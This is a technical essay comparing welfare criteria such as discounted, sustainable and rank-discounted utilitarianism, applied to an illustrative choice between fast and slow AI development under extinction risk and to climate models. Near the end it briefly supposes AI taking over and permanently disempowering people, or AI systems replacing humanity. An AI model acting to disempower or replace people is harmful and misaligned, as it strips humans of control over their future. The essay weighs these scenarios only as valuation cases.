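| Criterion | Ex post | Ex ante |
|---|---|---|
| DU | 83% | 83% |
| Calvo | 42% | 71% |
| SDU | 42% | 58% |
| RDU | 42% | 58% |
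| Mixed Bentham–Rawls, θ = 0.5 | 50% | 83% |
| Maximin | None | Never better, but equal up to 83% |

At a 50% risk of extinction, SDU's ranking depends on the order of averaging. Ex post, SDU is applied to each outcome before averaging. The fast path scores 3 if humanity survives and 0 if it ends, so its average is 1.5, below the alternative's 1.75. Ex ante, each generation's utility is averaged first, which gives the stream (1, 4, 3, 3, …) and a score of 2, above 1.75. The scores differ because generation 0 keeps its weight in the averaged stream but loses it ex post if humanity ends.

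Dietz and Asheim preferred ex post evaluation because different people would live in different outcomes. That argument is even stronger here, because nobody lives in one of the two outcomes, so a utility of 3 describes nobody's prospects. But ex post evaluation also brings back the inconsistency over time that they accepted for climate policy. Judged from generation 1, the SDU cutoff is 50% instead of 42%.

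The gap between the DU and SDU cutoffs depends on δ. At δ = 0.9, the cutoffs are 54% under DU and 49% under SDU. At δ = 0.99, both are within half a point of 50%, because the first two generations have so little weight that it hardly matters whether they are counted. SDU's cutoff rises with δ because a more patient society cares more about the lasting gain from 3 to 6.

The best argument for using zeros is that extinction destroys everything later generations would have had, and no amount of present wealth should make up for that loss. However, the ethical basis for SDU does not easily extend to extinction. HEF gives priority to later people because they would be poorer than people today, and after extinction there are no such people. One can still count the missing utility as a loss, as a utilitarian who adds up welfare does, but that argument does not rest on fairness to the worse off.

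Counting the generations after an extinction as zeros also means that earlier bad lives lower the score but earlier good lives don't raise it. If humanity ends after generation 1, the score is 0 whether generations 0 and 1 had utilities of 1 and 4 or 100 and 400. If both had −5, meaning lives so bad that it would be better not to live them, the score would be −3.75.

### Leaving missing generations out

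Another treatment counts only people who live. Growiec and Prettner use it in *The Paradox of Doom*, where the population drops to zero at extinction, so no later utility is counted. In the example, generations 0 and 1 keep their usual weights of a half and a quarter, later generations add nothing, and the bad outcome scores 1.5.

This does not affect DU, because adding zeros to a sum does not change it, but it makes a large difference for SDU. Generation 1 keeps its weight because no poorer generation follows it. Generation 0 also keeps its weight because it is worse off than generation 1. SDU therefore ranks the options as DU does, and the cutoff returns to 83%.

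This result needs a rule that SDU does not contain, namely that a generation without successors always counts. Without this rule, one might calculate future welfare as an empty sum, which equals 0, and compare generation 1 with that. The formula would then reintroduce the zeros and the 42% cutoff.

Asheim and Zuber (2015), in *Evaluating intergenerational risks*, trace the argument for this treatment to Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, who relied on John Harsanyi's idea of an impartial person who does not know whose life they will lead. Dasgupta and Heal concluded that society should discount each generation's utility by the chance that that generation will never exist. The calculation includes only lives that people actually lead, and those lives count even if humanity later ends.

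The drawback is that SDU then treats extinction just as DU does. Someone who turned to SDU because DU neglects the distant future will find that SDU still applies DU's full discounting to the end of humanity, the greatest possible loss to the distant future.

### Averaging over the people who live

Dietz and Asheim's extension of SDU to a changing population divides by the discounted number of people. One could try to apply their formula here by setting the population to zero after generation 1. The weights of people who live must add up to one, so generation 0 would get two-thirds of the weight and generation 1 would get one-third. The bad outcome would then score ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4 = 2.

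That is more than 1.75, so the fast path ranks higher under both DU and SDU even if p is 100%. A society following either criterion would choose certain extinction after two generations over a secure future in which everyone from generation 2 onward has a utility of 3. The average is higher because generation 1 is richer on the fast path, and the infinitely many people who never live do not lower it.

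Pooling people across the two possible outcomes before averaging does not solve the problem, because the fast path's score then falls only from 3 to 2 as p rises from 0 to 100%, and so still never drops to 1.75.

The formula causes no problem in Dietz and Asheim's climate study, where no policy affects how many people live, but it can give a disastrous answer about extinction.

The problem comes from averaging utility over all of time. Growiec and Prettner also consider a form of average utilitarianism that instead averages utility among the people alive at each date and then adds up these averages. A date at which nobody is alive contributes nothing to the total, so extinction still counts as a loss.

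In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, the philosophers Tarsney and Thomas (2022) draw a similar distinction between views that add up the value of every life and views that do not, such as average utilitarianism and RDU. Additive views generally give great weight to large changes in population, so they tend to prioritize humanity's long-term survival over the interests of people alive now.

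### Extinction compared with a poor future

To help choose between the treatments, suppose instead that the fast path goes wrong without killing everyone, and each generation after generation 1 survives with utility z. Their lives are worth living if z is positive. The table gives the level of z below which extinction ranks higher than survival.

| Treatment of missing generations | DU | SDU |
|---|---|---|
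| Count them as zero | 0 | 0 |
| Leave them out | 0 | 2 |
| Average over people who live | 2 | 3 |

When missing generations are left out, SDU ranks extinction above survival at z = 1.9. With the poor survivors, generation 1 loses its weight because it is better off than they are, and the score is 1.45. Without them, generation 1 keeps its weight and the score is 1.5. This ranking implies that it would be better for humanity to end than to continue forever with lives almost as good as those of generation 1 on the slow path. DU avoids this conclusion because an extra life with positive utility always raises its sum.

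The SDU score of a stream that settles at z is never higher than z. If extinction has a score above 0, survival that settles at any positive level below that score therefore ranks below extinction. The only way to avoid this is to give extinction a score of 0 or less, however well people lived beforehand.

Some people may accept that a permanently poor future would be worse than none. But it is hard to accept that a future of good lives would be worse than none only because someone earlier had a better life. This is a strong argument for the zeros, despite the problems that follow.

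### The date of extinction

Suppose the danger on the fast path comes later, so that humanity ends after generation 4 instead of generation 1. Three more generations then live, each with a utility of 6. When missing generations count as zero, the DU score of the bad outcome rises from 1.5 to 2.81, but its SDU score is still 0.

Both answers are hard to defend. Under DU, the fast path now ranks higher even if extinction is certain (2.81 against 1.75), so five generations of growing wealth outweigh an endless future with a utility of 3. Leaving missing generations out gives the same result under both DU and SDU.

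Under SDU with zeros, the cutoff stays at 42%, which looks more sensible. But it would also stay there if humanity ended after a million generations. SDU would rank a plan that gives a million generations good lives no higher than one that ends humanity in this generation. SDU is also indifferent to when a lasting decline begins, but that indifference at least reflects the endless generations who would live in poverty.

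*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), also by Growiec and Prettner, describes two extremes. Without discounting, a future in which humans never go extinct has infinite value, and extinction at any date leaves only a finite value. With discounting, early gains from growth can outweigh extinction even if it is certain to happen eventually. SDU with zeros lies between these positions, discounting the benefits of survival to richer generations but not the loss from extinction. It is also harsher than undiscounted utilitarianism in one respect, because it gives no value to delaying extinction, which would increase an undiscounted sum.

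### If humanity must end some day

In the analysis so far, humanity could survive for ever on both paths. Growiec and Prettner instead assume the same chance of extinction in every period, which makes extinction certain in the long run. They point out that more than 99% of all species that ever lived are thought to be extinct.

If missing generations are assigned zero utility, every possible stream ends in zeros. As long as no generation's utility is negative, SDU then gives every stream a score of 0, however long humanity lasts, so it cannot rank any policy above another. This happens even if the chance of extinction is only one in a million per generation.

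Averaging utilities before applying SDU usually does not help. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% per generation, a generation's average utility is its utility if it exists, multiplied by 0.999 for each earlier generation. This average goes to zero if utility has a ceiling, as in Jones's model when η is above 1. An SDU score cannot exceed the level to which a stream declines, so the ex ante score is also 0. It can be positive only if utility keeps growing at least as fast as the chance of survival shrinks.

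RDU and the Calvo criterion fail in the same way. DU does not, because a constant risk of extinction only lowers its discount factor, here from 0.5 to 0.4995.

Ex post SDU can rank policies again if there is some chance that humanity will never end, but the ranking depends only on that chance and on how well people would live in that case. For example, one plan gives everyone after generation 0 a utility of 3 for a million generations, after which humanity certainly ends. Another plan has a 99% probability of ending humanity after generation 0, and otherwise gives everyone after generation 0 a utility of 3 forever. SDU ranks the second plan higher, by 0.02 to 0, while DU ranks the first higher, by about 2 to 0.5.

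SDU therefore relies more than DU does on Asheim and Mitra's assumption that every generation will live, because the SDU score depends on what happens in the endless future. One could apply SDU when extinction is certain by leaving out the generations that never live, but then extinction can rank above a poor but decent life for everyone.

### Where zero lies

All these scores assume that 0 is a sensible value for a life that never happens. With the usual utility functions, it is not.

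If η is 2, as in Dietz and Asheim's study, utility can take the form −1/x, which is always negative. Suppose that the numbers in the example are levels of consumption instead of utilities:

| Outcome | Score with U = −1/x |
|---|---|
| Slow path | −0.71 |
| Fast path, humanity survives | −0.60 |
| Fast path, humanity ends after generation 1 | −0.56 |

Extinction has the best score of the three. The bad outcome's utility stream, (−1, −0.25, 0, 0, …), rises over time, so SDU gives it the same value as DU, and the end of humanity counts as a lasting improvement. A higher risk of extinction would therefore make the fast path more attractive.

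Giving missing generations zero consumption instead of zero utility leads to the opposite absurdity. Asheim notes that this kind of utility function need not be defined at zero well-being. With −1/x, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If extinction were valued this way, even the smallest risk of it would rule out the fast path and any other activity that might end humanity.

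The remedy is to choose the scale so that 0 has a meaning. Asheim and Zuber follow the convention in population ethics that a life is worth living if its well-being is above 0 and not worth living if it is below 0. Jones's constant has a similar purpose.

If utility is 7 − 1/x, as in his model with η = 2, the consumption levels in the example give utilities of 6, 6.5 and 6.67 on the slow path, and 6, 6.75 and 6.83 on the fast path if humanity survives. If missing generations count as zero, the highest acceptable risk is 6.1% under DU and 1.6% under SDU. The earlier cutoffs of 83% and 42% were so high only because AI doubled utility for ever in the original example. When people already have good lives and extra wealth adds little, even a small risk of extinction is too much. The choice of utility scale changes the cutoff far more than the choice between DU and SDU.

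### A risk on the slow path

The slow path was perfectly safe in the example, but developing AI slowly may leave humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. Suppose humanity ends after generation 1 on the slow path with probability q. With zeros for missing generations, the SDU score of the slow path is 1.75(1 − q), and the fast path wins if

p < 0.42 + 0.58q

If q is 10%, the SDU cutoff rises from 42% to 47.5%, and the DU cutoff rises from 83% to 88%. A separate danger that threatens both paths equally, such as an asteroid, does not change the SDU cutoff because it lowers both scores in the same proportion.

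For SDU, q is the total risk over all future time, since the date of extinction makes no difference. SDU can therefore favour speed. Suppose that on the slow path, from generation 1 onward, each generation has a 1% chance of being the last, and that successful AI on the fast path would end all such dangers. Humanity is then certain to die out eventually on the slow path, so SDU scores that path 0 and favours the fast path at any risk short of certain extinction. Under DU, the cutoff rises only to 84%, because most of the danger on the slow path is far in the future.

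Trammell and Aschenbrenner's distinction between the risk of having a technology and the risk of developing a new one matters even more under SDU than under DU. SDU gives great weight to slower development if it prevents extinction, but can require a gamble that few people would take if slower development only prolongs the period of danger. The result depends on whether AI could make humanity safe for ever, because both paths would score 0 if some danger also remained on the fast path.

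### What SDU adds to the debate on AI speed

In Jones's single gamble, SDU gives exactly the same cutoffs as Jones's own calculation if AI brings only wealth and missing generations count as zero. Consumption then rises for as long as people live, so SDU agrees with DU about both paths. Extinction is immediate, so it scores 0 under both rules.

The rules differ only if people enjoy good lives before extinction. SDU's cutoff equals DU's cutoff multiplied by the share of the surviving path's DU score that comes from people who live after the danger. In the example, that share is half. If the danger comes after five years and the discount rate is 2% a year, the share is around nine-tenths, so a DU cutoff of 5% becomes about 4.5% under SDU. With the short timescales AI forecasters discuss, replacing DU with SDU hardly changes how much extinction risk is acceptable.

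Choosing SDU over DU makes more difference when the danger is further away. Suppose the risk of extinction on the fast path is 10%, and generation 0 can reduce it to 9% by giving up some utility. If humanity would end after generation 1, a sacrifice of up to 0.03 units is worthwhile under DU, and up to 0.066 under SDU. If humanity would end after generation 4, the limit falls to about 0.004 under DU but stays at 0.066 under SDU. Someone who wants society to invest now in preventing distant extinction therefore has a reason to prefer SDU, at least if humanity could survive forever.

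Its clearest contribution concerns disasters that leave survivors. Growiec and Prettner note that Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes cases in which AI takes over and permanently disempowers people without killing them. If this happens after generation 1 and everyone from then on has a utility of 1, the bad outcome, (1, 4, 1, 1, …), has the same DU score as the slow path, 1.75, because generation 1's prosperity makes up for the permanent loss to all later generations. DU therefore ranks the fast path higher at any risk short of certainty.

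Under SDU, the bad outcome scores 1, and the fast path ranks higher only if the risk is below 62.5%. RDU and the Calvo criterion give the same figure. This calculation doesn't require a special rule for missing people or a meaning for zero. The people who bear the loss exist, are poorer than generation 1, and belong to an endless series of generations, which is the situation HEF was meant for. SDU therefore has a firmer basis for judging a permanent loss of control than for judging extinction.

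SDU does not determine whether such a loss is likely, how good life under it would be, or who counts as a later generation. *Suicidal Compassion*, a commentary in AI Frontiers (2026), warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs. If AI systems replaced humanity after generation 1, and each later generation of them had a utility of 6, counted the same as human utility, the outcome would score 3 under DU, SDU, RDU and the Calvo criterion. The fast path would then be better at every p, and no rule for discounting later generations could settle whether that conclusion is right.

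## Criteria designed for people who may never exist

In the AI example, SDU, RDU and the Calvo criterion all needed an extra rule for generations that never live. Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber have extended RDU so that the formula itself includes the number of lives and the chance that each one occurs.

### Critical levels

Their starting point is critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up how far each person's utility lies above a fixed critical level c:

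welfare = Σ (utility − c)

The sum includes everyone who ever lives. Adding a person makes the world better if their utility is above c, worse if it is below c, and neither if it equals c. A life with utility above 0 is worth living, so c can be 0 or higher.

With c = 0, the criterion is total utilitarianism, under which enough barely good lives outweigh any number of excellent ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, ten people with utility 100 have a total of 1,000, while 1,001 people with utility 1 have a total of 1,001.

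Raising c creates a different problem. If c is 2, a person with utility 1 has a life worth living but lowers the total by 1. Ten people with terrible lives at −100 therefore score −1,020, which is better than the −1,021 scored by 1,021 people with utility 1. Gustaf Arrhenius called this the Very Sadistic Conclusion. Asheim and Zuber (2014) point out in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion* that critical-level utilitarianism leads to either this or the Repugnant Conclusion, whatever c is. Average utilitarianism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it counts an added life of misery as an improvement if everyone else is even more miserable.

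### Rank-discounting when numbers vary

Both conclusions arise because adding more people at the same level can change the total without limit. Rank-discounted critical-level utilitarianism (RDCLU) sets a limit by applying RDU's discounting by rank to individual people:

welfare = Σ βʳ (u₍ᵣ₎ − c)

Here u₍₁₎ is again the utility of the worst-off person, and β is a rank-discount factor between 0 and 1. The scores below are scaled so that the worst-off person has weight 1 − β. A population of n people who all have utility u then scores (1 − βⁿ)(u − c), which never exceeds u − c, however large n is.

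With β = 0.99 and c = 0, a population in which everyone has utility 1 scores less than 1, whatever its size. A population of eleven people with utility 10 scores 1.05, so it ranks above all such populations. With c = 2, a population of any size with everyone at utility 1 scores above −1, while the ten people at −100 score −9.75.

Asheim and Zuber derive the formula from seven axioms. Three require the ranking to be complete and continuous and to treat everyone equally. Two more require that adding the same person to two populations leave their order unchanged, but only if that person is the worst off in both, or if the populations are the same size and that person is the best off in both. Adding a worst-off person moves everyone else up one place, and the order can stay the same only if each place has β times the weight of the place before it.

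A sixth axiom introduces c. The last axiom requires that whenever one population is better than another, some population whose members are all equally well off, as large as one likes, ranks between them. Critical-level utilitarianism violates this axiom. Without discounting, a huge population of equally well-off people is enormously good or bad unless everyone is exactly at c, so the axiom requires β to be below 1.

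As β approaches 1, the criterion approaches critical-level utilitarianism. As β approaches 0, it approaches a form of leximin, which compares the worst-off people first. Leximin of this form ranks a single person with utility 5.01 above any number of people with utility 5, which Asheim and Zuber consider disqualifying.

The effective critical level in RDCLU can be far above c. Suppose k people have utility u, and one more person with a lower utility v is born. The newcomer takes the first place and pushes the others back, so the score rises only if

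v − c > (1 − βᵏ)(u − c)

With β = 0.99, c = 0 and u = 10, adding a person raises the score only if that person's utility is above 0.96 when 10 people already exist, above 6.3 when there are 100, and above 9.99 when there are 1,000. In a large population of equally prosperous people, adding almost anyone poorer than the rest lowers the score.

RDCLU thus violates the mere addition principle, under which an extra life worth living never makes things worse. In *Evaluating intergenerational risks*, Asheim and Zuber reply that adding poor people increases relative poverty. They also prove that no complete and consistent ranking can satisfy mere addition together with their last axiom, a preference for more equal distributions, and priority for lives worth living over lives that are not.

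The reply explains some of these verdicts better than others. If 100 people have utility 10, adding ten people with utility 1 lowers the score from 6.34 to 5.83, but adding one person with utility −1 lowers it only to 6.27. The criterion therefore ranks creating one life not worth living above creating ten lives worth living.

RDCLU also favours smaller populations. Suppose 200 units of a good must be shared equally, one unit is enough to reach the critical level, and η is 2. Critical-level utilitarianism recommends 100 people with 2 units each. With β = 0.99, RDCLU recommends 79 people with about 2.5 each.

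### Ranking possible people

The probability-adjusted version in *Evaluating intergenerational risks* extends RDCLU to uncertain outcomes. It treats someone who would live well in one outcome and someone who would live badly in another as two different possible people. All possible people, from every outcome and every date, then stand in one line from worst off to best off. Each takes up as much room as their probability of existing, so a person who is sure to live takes up one full place and a person with a 30% chance takes up 0.3 of a place. The formula adds up utility along the line:

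welfare = ∫₀^ν e^(−rρ) (u(ρ) − c) dρ

Here ρ is a position in the line, u(ρ) is the utility of the possible person at that position, and ν is the length of the line, which equals the expected number of people. The rank-discount rate r plays the same role as β, since β = e^(−r). After scaling, a possible person who occupies the line from position a to position b has weight βᵃ − βᵇ.

People who never live in any outcome are not counted, so the criterion does not need to assign a utility to extinction. The risk of extinction makes later people less likely to exist, which lowers the expected number of people counted.

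If each generation survives with the same probability and later generations are better off, the criterion discounts them both because they may never exist and because they are richer. As r approaches zero, only the first reason remains, as in Dasgupta and Heal's rule. If later generations are poorer, the chance that they never exist lowers their weight, while their being poorer raises it.

When everybody has the same utility, only the expected number of people matters. Asheim and Zuber note that the criterion is then indifferent between 10 billion people living for 100 years and 1 billion living for 1,000 years. It is also indifferent between a certain population of 100 and an even chance of 200 or none. Survival has no value beyond the lives it adds, so someone who would accept fewer expected lives to avoid extinction will think the criterion gives extinction too little weight.

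### The AI example in one line

The criterion applies only to finite populations, so suppose that humanity in the AI example can last for at most 102 generations of one person each. The utilities are the same as before, so the last 100 generations have utility 3 on the slow path and 6 on the fast path if they exist. The fast path ends humanity after generation 1 with probability p. The table shows the calculation for p = 50%, β = 0.99 and c = 0.

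| People | Utility | Place in the line | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, generation 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
| Slow, generation 1 | 2 | 1 to 2 | 0.0099 | 0.020 |
| Slow, later generations | 3 | 2 to 102 | 0.6214 | 1.864 |
| Fast, generation 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
| Fast, generation 1 | 4 | 1 to 2 | 0.0099 | 0.040 |
| Fast, later generations | 6 | 2 to 52 | 0.3871 | 2.323 |

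The slow path scores 1.89 and the fast path 2.37. The risk cuts the number of places that later generations occupy from 100 to 50, but their weight falls by less than half because the places they lose are the most heavily discounted. The fast path stays ahead until p reaches 62.6%. The next table gives this cutoff for other values of β and c.

| Rank-discount factor | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
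| β = 1 (no rank-discounting) | 50.3% | 60.4% | 75.5% |
| β = 0.99 | 62.6% | 71.4% | 83.4% |
| β = 0.9 | 94.1% | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| β = 0.5 | 99.7% | Any risk | Any risk |

Raising the critical level, c, makes extinction more acceptable because it removes a larger share of the secure future's value. When c rises from 0 to 2, a life at 3 loses two-thirds of its value, while a life at 6 loses one-third. At c = 3, the later generations on the slow path add nothing, and the fast path ranks higher even if extinction is certain.

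Stronger rank-discounting has the same effect. The later generations on the fast path are the best off, so they rank last, and once a few of them are likely to exist, further ones hardly count. The effect grows with the length of the possible future. At β = 0.99 and c = 0, the cutoff rises from 62.6% with 100 later generations to 93.2% with 1,000 and 99.3% with 10,000. Without rank-discounting, it stays at about 50%. As the number of possible later generations grows without limit, the criterion accepts any extinction risk below 100%, whereas SDU with zeros for missing generations kept its cutoff at 42%.

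A fast path that leads to poverty instead of extinction also creates a problem. With c = 0 and β = 0.5, ending humanity after generation 1 ranks above survival for 100 more generations if their utility is below 2. The threshold falls to 0.46 at β = 0.9 and to 0.05 at β = 0.99. Asheim and Zuber acknowledge this implication. If well-being declines over time, a higher chance of extinction can be an improvement, because it leaves more weight for the better-off earlier generations. RDU therefore does not protect against lasting decline in the same way when policy can affect who exists.

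RDCLU avoids the Very Sadistic Conclusion, which applies however terrible the population is, but it still allows milder versions if c is positive. With c = 2 and β = 0.99, one person at −50 scores −0.52 and 100 people with utility 1 score −0.63, so the one person at −50 ranks higher. Asheim and Zuber prove that a perfectly equal population with lives worth living always ranks above a perfectly equal population without them if and only if c is 0. This is a good reason to use the first column of the table, which also has the lowest cutoffs.

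Like RDU, the criterion is not time consistent, and uncertainty makes this worse. People in outcomes that never came about are still included in the ranking, so a society that has survived the danger may have to either keep counting people who would have lived had things gone differently or revise its plans.

### Extinction risk in a climate model

Méjean and colleagues compared criteria in a climate model where policy changes the chance of extinction, but they did not test rank-discounting. Their welfare function multiplies average utility by the number of people who ever live, with that number raised to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives average utilitarianism and a power of 1 gives total utilitarianism. They measure utility from a threshold level of consumption, average welfare over possible dates of extinction, and do not discount for time.

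The yearly risk of extinction starts at 0.1% and rises with each degree of warming above 1 °C. The three policies are business as usual, limiting warming to 3 °C, and limiting it to 2 °C. The table gives the best policy when each extra degree adds one in a million to the yearly risk.

| Power on population size | η up to 1 | η from 1.5 to 2.5 | η of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 2 °C | 3 °C | Business as usual |
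| 0.1 | 2 °C | 3 °C | 2 °C |
| 1 (total) | 2 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C |

Stronger concern for the worse off, expressed as a higher η, can raise or lower the effort to prevent extinction. Technical progress makes later generations richer, so raising η at first favours the poorer present generation, which pays for emissions cuts. Under average utilitarianism, the cuts keep shrinking as η rises, until the preferred policy is business as usual. But if population size matters even slightly, the effect reverses at high values of η. A higher η reduces both the value of adding prosperous lives and the welfare lost through the policy. Méjean and colleagues found that the value falls faster at first and the loss falls faster later.

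In a follow-up, *When opposites attract*, Méjean, Pottier and colleagues searched over 250 limits on total carbon dioxide emissions from 2015 to 2250, ranging from 400 to 5,800 billion tonnes. With η at 2.5 and a power of 0.5, the best limit is 4,600 billion tonnes if warming does not affect the risk of extinction. It falls to 2,800 billion if each degree of warming adds one in ten million to the yearly risk. If each degree adds between 0.1% and 1%, the strictest limit is best for every combination of values they tried. At 10% per degree, the best limit is looser, because later generations are so unlikely to exist that society may as well consume now.

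The published version, *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (2023), describes the catastrophe as a sharp fall in population and consumption per person instead of extinction. It again finds strict limits best whether inequality aversion is low or high. Higher aversion gives less weight to ordinary damage in a rich future but more to the catastrophe.

The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the numbers. Méjean and colleagues call their risk figures illustrative because there are no data to estimate them from, and they chose the smallest figure only because it was several orders of magnitude below the background risk. The tiny risks matter because the model counts benefits over at least 10,000 years. With a much shorter horizon, the model can wrongly favour business as usual.

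Rank-discounting gives a simpler answer in the AI example, where each generation is better off than the last. Suppose generation 0 can lower the extinction risk on the fast path from 10% to 9%, which adds one expected life with utility 6. With c = 0 and no rank-discounting, a sacrifice of up to 6 units is worthwhile, even though generation 0 has only 1. With rank-discounting, the limit falls to 2.4 units at β = 0.99 and 0.0004 at β = 0.9. Because generation 0 is the worst off, its sacrifice gets more weight than the extra life, so in this example rank-discounting always reduces the effort to prevent extinction.

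### How much should another good life count?

The main objection to these criteria is that they give little value to extra prosperous lives. At β = 0.99, the first 69 places in the line carry half the total weight of an endless line, and the first 459 carry 99%. A future of a million generations with good lives therefore counts as hardly better than one of 500. People who regard extinction as the worst possible outcome usually do so because of the vast number of lives it would prevent, and rank-discounting greatly weakens that reason.

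Defenders can reply that any rule without such a limit lets the number of people override every other consideration. Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, describe two tyrannies, one in which a single worst-off person decides every comparison and one in which a sufficiently large number of better-off people do. They show that any criterion that treats people equally, and whose ranking does not change when both populations are copied, must allow one or the other. In population ethics, the corresponding choice is between preferring a tiny population with very good lives and accepting the Repugnant Conclusion.

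Rank-discounting escapes because copying every person can change its rankings. With β = 0.9 and c = 0, a population of two people with utilities 1 and 10 scores 1, and a population of two people with 2 each scores 0.38. With a hundred copies of every person, the scores become 1.0002 and 2, so the order reverses. For any fixed β, rank-discounting reverts to the rule that compares the worst off first when the population is large enough.

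The compromise therefore holds only over a certain range of population sizes, and β must be chosen to fit the size. If a generation has 8 billion people instead of one, a factor of 0.99 per generation requires a per-person β about one part in a trillion below 1. A β even closer to 1 would give more weight to preventing extinction, but more excellent lives would then be needed to outrank every population of barely good ones. The axioms require only that β be below 1, so they do not settle how to balance these concerns.

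In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson question whether the balance is needed. They argue that earlier definitions of the Repugnant Conclusion were too narrow because they left out similar cases. Average utilitarianism, for example, sometimes recommends worse lives over better ones where total utilitarianism does not. Since no approach avoids such results entirely, they conclude that population ethics should not require a criterion to avoid them. If they are right, the case for rank-discounting rests mainly on its priority for the worse off. The utility function can also express that priority, as in the work of Méjean and colleagues, without making the millionth good life almost worthless.
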